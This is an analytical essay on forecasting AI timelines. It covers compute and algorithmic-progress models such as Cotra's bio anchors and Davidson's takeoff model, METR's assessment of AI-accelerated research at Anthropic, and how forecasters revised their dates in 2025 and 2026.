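Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. For the second assumption, they used a standard equation from the economics of innovation, in which A increases each year by an amount proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of methods is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. The number λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run:

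growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Putting the two results together, with C and E both growing at the rate g, gives:

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, both time horizons and compute grew at steady rates, so s must have been constant. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. With the estimated values of about 0.45 for s and 0.95 for λ ÷ β, ten times as much compute for research and training makes time horizons almost eight times as long.

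They checked whether s was constant by comparing small and large models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share the same methods. Horizons rose with compute in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how well each model balanced size and data. But the line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, and two families are limited evidence.

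The projection uses OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes steady growth after that. Under these assumptions, compute growth slows from about 2028, and a model that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 rather than in 2029, as on the old trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If returns to compute are also diminishing, as the flattening may indicate, even a model that completes one-week tasks half the time is delayed by seven years instead of two.

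Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

Recent progress fits the model less well. Time horizons now double about every four months instead of seven, even though compute for the largest language models has grown at about the same rate throughout. Either laboratories' total research compute began growing faster while compute for the largest runs did not, or something other than compute is now driving the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours in November 2025. At four months per doubling, a successor would reach one month in the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The delay would then matter less for the one-month milestone, but it would still apply to horizons of years.

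### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded the possibility that AI does so much of the research that better models lead to better methods even without more compute. Each improvement would then help produce the next.

The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, had access to data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration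 to help from AI, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as one jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but that the internal models make this reading hard to defend. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving AI.) METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding.

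Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say the threshold had been met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the published findings already satisfied both conditions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*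 (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an earlier warning threshold.

To double the overall pace of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast. At the rates used above, training compute adds 0.56 OOMs a year and better methods add 0.48. If compute growth stays the same, doubling the total requires methods to add 1.51 OOMs a year, 3.2 times their old rate. Cotra estimates 2 to 3 times for this step. She then assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter about equally to finding better methods, so labour has to rise by the square of this 2- to 3-fold increase, or 4- to 9-fold. Because faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

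More direct measurements give lower figures, though they measure different things. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up over the older model. However, models do best on tasks with a clear measure of success, as this one had, and the trial had no group working without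 AI.

The next table shows how acceleration would change the dates if a doubling in the pace of benchmark progress means that effective compute is growing twice as fast. The last column also applies an invented rule that the pace doubles again with every 2 OOMs gained.

| Remaining gap | Old pace | Twice the old pace | Twice the old pace, doubling again every 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 2.9 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
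| 6 OOMs | 5.8 years | 2.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 8 OOMs | 7.8 years | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |

If acceleration compounds this strongly, the size of the gap hardly affects the date. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) within a year. But training and deploying a large model take months, so the shortest times in the table are unrealistic. If the speed-up is 1.4-fold and doesn't compound, closing a gap of 6 OOMs takes about four years.

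### Are experiments the limit?

Whether the acceleration can compound depends largely on how much progress researchers can make without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the problem in terms of complements, inputs that are each of little use without the other. It lists several possible bottlenecks, including compute for experiments, training and running the AI researchers, and human labour for any work that AI can't do.

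Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 10 while compute for experiments stays the same. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that compute is the only input that matters, methods improve no faster. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses an equation in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which implies that methods improve 3.5 times as fast. If labour and compute are stronger complements, for example if progress follows their harmonic mean, methods improve only 1.8 times as fast, and even unlimited labour can't make them improve more than twice as fast. Since doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve 3.2 times as fast, METR's central estimate is hard to reconcile with strong complements, unless Anthropic's researchers also had more compute for their experiments.

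Anthropic probably also increased its compute for experiments. This is the main objection in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, to METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments too. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased this compute in proportion to the help from AI, AI's share falls below 50%.

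Under Greenblatt's equation, if compute is unchanged, labour has to rise about 8-fold for methods to improve 3.2 times as fast. If compute for experiments rises in step with labour, each needs to rise only 3.2-fold, and labour then accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share leaves 44% for AI. The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. The company's fast-growing spending on compute is consistent with this but doesn't show how much went to experiments.

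The two explanations imply the same progress so far but different progress later. If AI labour was mainly responsible, acceleration could continue after spending reaches its limit. If AI labour needed compute to grow with it, the limits on money, lead times and factories would also slow AI-assisted research, and an acceleration in 2027 could give way to a slowdown in the early 2030s. Forecasters in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) thought that progress in techniques applied after pretraining was the most likely to speed up sharply, and that a significant acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. They put the chance of a threefold acceleration at only about 20% if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month.

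Acceleration might compound, but the compute objection seems strong enough that we shouldn't assume it will. A reasonable forecast gives substantial weight to a pace somewhat above 10.7-fold a year until about 2030, and some weight to a much faster pace.

### Why forecasts bunch before 2030 and then trail off

Many forecasts put a large share of their probability in the next few years and spread much of the rest over decades. This follows from uncertainty about the size of the gap, combined with a pace of progress that is fast now and probably slower later. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, for example, gives a median of three years to general AI but predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

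The earlier approximation of Cotra's prior, with everything below 1e30 FLOP removed, shows how the pattern arises. The table gives the probability that effective compute has reached the requirement by each date.

| By the end of | Steady 10.7-fold growth | Growth slowing to 3-fold after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 31% | 31% |
| 2035 | 66% | 49% |
| 2040 | Over 80% | 64% |
| 2050 | Nearly 90% or more | 82% |

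With the slowdown, the probability rises by about 7.5 percentage points a year until 2030, by 3.6 points a year from 2030 to 2035, and by less than 2 points a year in the 2040s. The rise slows after 2030 because the field tests fewer OOMs each year, not because of anything about the requirement itself. Without a slowdown, the probability rises by about 7 points a year until 2035.

If 2030 passes without transformative AI, forecasters who expect a slowdown should move their median date back by more than the time that has passed, because the most promising years would be over and each remaining OOM would take about twice as long. Acceleration moves probability from the 2030s into the next few years, which makes the early peak higher. The possibility that deep learning needs a missing idea makes the tail longer.

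### Counting one event several times

The warning against counting spending separately from the capability gains behind it also applies to revenue. Better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute, which helps train better models. Todd calls this a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rises in capability, revenue and spending are each twice as likely if the gap is small as if it is large. A forecaster who starts with a 50% chance that the gap is small and treats the three rises as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, and ends at 89%. If revenue and spending rose only because capability did, they add nothing once she has counted capability, and she should end at 67%. Revenue can still be evidence of something that benchmarks don't measure, such as whether models are useful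 in ordinary work, so the right answer may be a little higher than 67%, but it is far below 89%.

Combined revenue growth can also seem to accelerate when no individual company is growing faster than before. Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so combined growth sped up partly because Anthropic came to account for a larger share of the total.

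The calculation of years can also count the same effect twice. An estimate that methods now improve 10-fold a year, like the one in Epoch AI's February essay, may already include the help that researchers get from AI, so doubling it because of METR's finding could count that help twice. Similarly, a forecaster who slows compute growth after 2030 because of lead times would count the same slowdown twice by also adding the delay that Whitfill and colleagues project.

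Better methods are the easiest gain to count twice, because they raise today's effective compute and also lower the raw FLOP that a transformative model would need. A forecaster who states the requirement in 2020 terms should count only the increase in effective compute. If methods improve tenfold and she counts both effects, she will shrink the gap by 2 OOMs instead of 1. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that makes her forecast about a year too early.

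## Checking the method against earlier forecasts

People have used compute to forecast advanced AI since at least the 1980s. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts, Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, based on how many operations per second the human brain does. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach, and each predicted the late 2020s. Moravec's first date was wrong, but we can't tell from that alone whether he misjudged the compute required, the pace of computing progress, or both, so we have to check the steps of old forecasts separately to learn more from them.

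### What can be scored so far

People can check a forecast of an input, such as the cost of the largest training run in 2025, against estimates made soon after the date, but no one can check a forecast of required compute until someone trains a transformative model.

Even the first training run to produce transformative AI will give only an upper limit on the compute needed, because a smaller run with a better design might also have worked. It will also be uncertain how much compute the same run would have needed with 2020 methods, since that depends on how fast methods improved. For a run in 2030, researchers would multiply the compute by about 1,000 if methods improved 2-fold a year, and by about a million if they improved 4-fold.

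The failures so far allow one weak test. Cotra's 2020 prior, as approximated earlier, gave about a 17% chance that 1e30 FLOP or less would be enough. The field has now reached that level without producing transformative AI, so her forecast did better than one of 50% and slightly worse than one of 1%. But this test can't distinguish a requirement of 1e33 FLOP from one of 1e36, which are about three years apart at the recent pace.

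### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

Cotra's model gave a 46% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050, which puts its median in the early 2050s. Her own median was 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which triples the odds.

Her main reason was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. She had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because that AI would soon produce AI that could do the rest. A model that only had to automate AI research could be smaller and learn mostly from short tasks. It also might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that need had been her main reason for expecting long training horizons.

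She also found that a dollar bought almost ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated. Newer chips were about 2.5 times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid about 40% of the rental price, and training ran at half of the chips' rated speed instead of a third. Other reasons for the change in her forecast were that deep learning had not stalled and that scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected. She said, though, that most of the change came from further thought and discussion rather than from events.

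Cotra's largest mistake now appears to be separate from these reasons. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, an improvement of 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year. The study of image classifiers she relied on had found a halving every 16 months, or 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI, and she said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Over six years, improving 1.3-fold a year makes methods only about 5 times better, which is 2.2 OOMs less than improving 3-fold a year does. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* suggests that she was misled by an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements.

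Her forecast of physical compute was close. In 2020 she expected the largest run of 2025 to use 4e26 FLOP, costing $1 billion at about 4e17 FLOP per dollar. Grok 4 used about 5e26. This was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. Grok 4 cost only half as much as she expected, and each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much compute. Her 2022 correction overshot, raising the expected compute per dollar in 2025 to 3.8e18 FLOP. That is nearly four times what Grok 4's estimated cost implies, although xAI may have paid less than the rental price used in that estimate.

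### Rerunning Davidson's model

Davidson started from Cotra's approach but let AI speed up research before it could do everything. In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he explains that spending also accelerates as general AI gets closer. With its original settings, his model predicted that AI able to do all economic tasks would arrive in about 2040. In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox compared those settings with Epoch AI's data and reran the model.

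*What Happened With Bio Anchors* made the comparison well known. It reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. However, both forecasters ignored the growing length of training runs and expected methods to improve about 1.3-fold a year instead of 3-fold. On these numbers, underestimating the improvement in methods accounts for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude.

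Crox's own figures differ, at 2.5-fold expected growth and about 12-fold actual growth. His expected figure leaves about 1.9-fold for physical compute, which actually grew at least 4-fold, so physical compute accounts for nearly half of the error. His lower figure for expected growth also fits Cotra's forecast better, because her inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to only 2.1- to 2.5-fold a year. She was right about the size of the largest run in 2025 but expected growth to slow sharply afterwards. Underestimating progress in methods was therefore an important mistake, but the forecast also underestimated growth in physical compute.

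| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and methods | Late 2034 |
| Lower required compute | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the average of three scenarios, which end in 2026 (aggressive), 2027 or 2028 (central) and 2035 (conservative). *What Happened With Bio Anchors* attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's data alone, but the new growth rates by themselves move the model's date only to late 2034.

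The rest of the shift comes from a judgment about required compute. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, relying partly on a METR test in which such models matched human researchers who had worked for about four hours. In Davidson's model, going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over 5 OOMs, so Crox lowered the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. The 2.5% can't be checked the way a training budget can, and Crox admitted that it was hard to ground in data and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

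His requirement assumes 2022 methods, so it is about 2e33 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is 3.3 orders of magnitude above today's frontier and close to Epoch AI's 2023 figure. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the gap would close in early 2030.

Changing only the growth rate also shifts Cotra's forecast a lot. Her updated prior gives a median gap of 6.8 OOMs, which would close in mid-2033 at 10.7-fold growth a year. Correcting the growth rate therefore brings both forecasts to 2033 or 2034, as long as growth doesn't slow first.

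Some of Crox's short-term predictions can already be checked. He predicted in his central scenario that the leading companies' revenue would grow 3- to 10-fold in 2025, and Todd reports that it grew 4.7-fold. Crox also assumed that growth in compute would begin to slow in 2025, but the data don't yet show a slowdown. In his aggressive scenario, AI automates all tasks by the end of 2026, which is less than a month away and will almost certainly not happen.

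### What superforecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's inputs, including her 2022 figure for compute per dollar.

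| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $490 million in 2025 (Grok 4) |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 | 7e17 in 2024 | 1e18 in 2025 (Grok 4) |
| Yearly growth in the cost of the largest run | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
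| Yearly improvement in methods | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 3-fold |

Most of the growth forecasts are averages to 2050 or 2100, so a few years of data can't show whether they are right. The forecasts of training costs for 2024 and 2025 can be scored, and the superforecasters did much worse than Cotra. Hadshar found that the largest run had already passed their forecast of $35 million by 2023, and Grok 4 cost 14 times that forecast. Many of the superforecasters had applied a modest multiplier to recent costs, and some argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. Cotra had instead asked what large companies could afford and what they stood to gain. Jones reasoned in a similar way in 2020 and wrongly expected far larger models within months, but Cotra's forecast over five years was within a factor of about two of the actual cost.

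Forecasts of hardware prices are harder to score because prices can be measured in several ways. The tournament question was about the retail price of a chip, whereas the Grok 4 figure is based on rental prices and the speed chips reach in practice. The superforecasters were closer to the Grok 4 figure than Cotra was. Hadshar, who used Epoch AI's estimates from 2023, judged both forecasts inaccurate and the superforecasters' worse.

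The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra only about methods. Their forecast about methods was more accurate than hers, though they were asked about image classifiers rather than AI in general.

With the superforecasters' answers as inputs, Cotra's model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and a median date of about 2090, mostly because spending grew so slowly. When the tournament's organisers asked the superforecasters directly for the chance by 2070, they said 3.75%. The organisers had told them that transformative AI meant world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a year. The superforecasters also gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is inconsistent, because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. Their long timelines evidently didn't come from their forecasts of the inputs, so correcting those forecasts might not have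 changed their minds.

### Who changed their minds in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecast revisions. Its researchers wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025. In December 2024, one of them, Eli Lifland, gave 2032 as his median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. He moved it to 2031 in April 2025, and then to 2033 in July after the group corrected errors in its model.

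Press reports then made the group's views seem to have changed more than they had. In January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* pointed out that several newspapers had presented a forecast based on Lifland's settings as the view of his colleague Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress.

In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their dates for the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because new models and an improved version of METR's test led them to shorten their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and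 4.5 for Lifland.

Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total change. Like Crox's 2.5%, the new requirement is a judgment that nobody can check yet.

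By August their dates were only slightly earlier, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and a third author, Brendan Halstead, had added two methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One extrapolates revenue. The other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. If U is the uplift today and the uplift minus one doubles every d months, the time to reach a target uplift T is:

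months = d × log2((T − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the target at 20. This gives 21 months, or May 2028. If the uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, the same calculation would give 33 months.

Kokotajlo became more confident because three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and uplift, gave nearly the same date. But he chose the settings for all three, and the authors concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Comparing *AI 2027* with actual events is a better test, since they wrote the scenario in advance. They estimate that events are moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. *AI 2027* was right about the automation of programming in early 2026 but wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

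Other forecasters also moved towards earlier dates. In March 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote that the world was "around the 90th percentile" of his 2021 timelines, apparently meaning that progress had been faster than in about nine tenths of the futures he had considered likely. He added that transformative AI within one to four years was consistent with current trends. A well-calibrated forecaster should see progress this fast about one time in ten, so this result alone isn't strong evidence against his method.

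In July, Wiblin brought his dates forward by about a year. In January he had thought fully automated AI research plausible by 2029 or 2030 and would have been shocked to see it in 2027. By July he considered 2028 plausible and 2027 imaginable. He had expected time horizons to keep doubling every four months, so that didn't surprise him. He was surprised that useful agents had arrived about a year early, that revenue had grown so fast and that AI seemed to be speeding up Anthropic's research. The agents probably explain much of the revenue growth and the faster research. He weighed all this against the models' continuing weakness at messy real-world work.

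In April 2025, Erdil forecast a much later date, with a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Besides revenue, he considered the compute needed to run AI workers. He expected them to need at least as much as the brains of the people they replace. He calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion of yearly spending could buy 1e26 FLOP per second, about ten times the total for all human brains.

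This input is already growing ahead of Erdil's schedule. At the end of 2025, the world's working AI chips had a combined capacity of 1.6e22 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 16 million H100s. If that total kept tripling each year, it would match the computing capacity of all human brains combined in late 2031, though chip factories probably can't keep up for that long. His other reasons, such as his view that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, are harder to check.

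### Evidence or mood?

Opinions about AI progress have swung more than measurements of it. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new ones, he felt they were transforming his profession. As Wiblin notes, many people saw GPT-5 as a flop that year, although it was exactly on the existing trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Someone who followed the index would have had little reason to become pessimistic in the autumn or to reverse their view in December.

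Karpathy had still learned something, because the agents had improved. It is a mistake, though, to count a change in how people talk about AI as further evidence. The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to some company researchers' repeated predictions that AI research will soon be automated. That is reasonable if the researchers have seen unreleased results, but not if they are only repeating one another.

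Cotra was unusually open about these pressures when she changed her forecast in 2022. Most of her social circle expected transformative AI soon, and people had often told her that her timelines were too long but almost never that they were too short. She also suspected that she was updating too slowly, since a large change would make her earlier view look unreasonable.

Dated predictions about specific results make it easier to tell whether a forecaster is responding to evidence or to mood. Cotra published a set of predictions for 2026 on 14 January. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative". Anyone can check this error because the forecasts were about events.

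Such errors go in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much after overestimating progress in 2025. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But two people can predict the same scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, if only one of them thinks benchmarks measure progress towards it.
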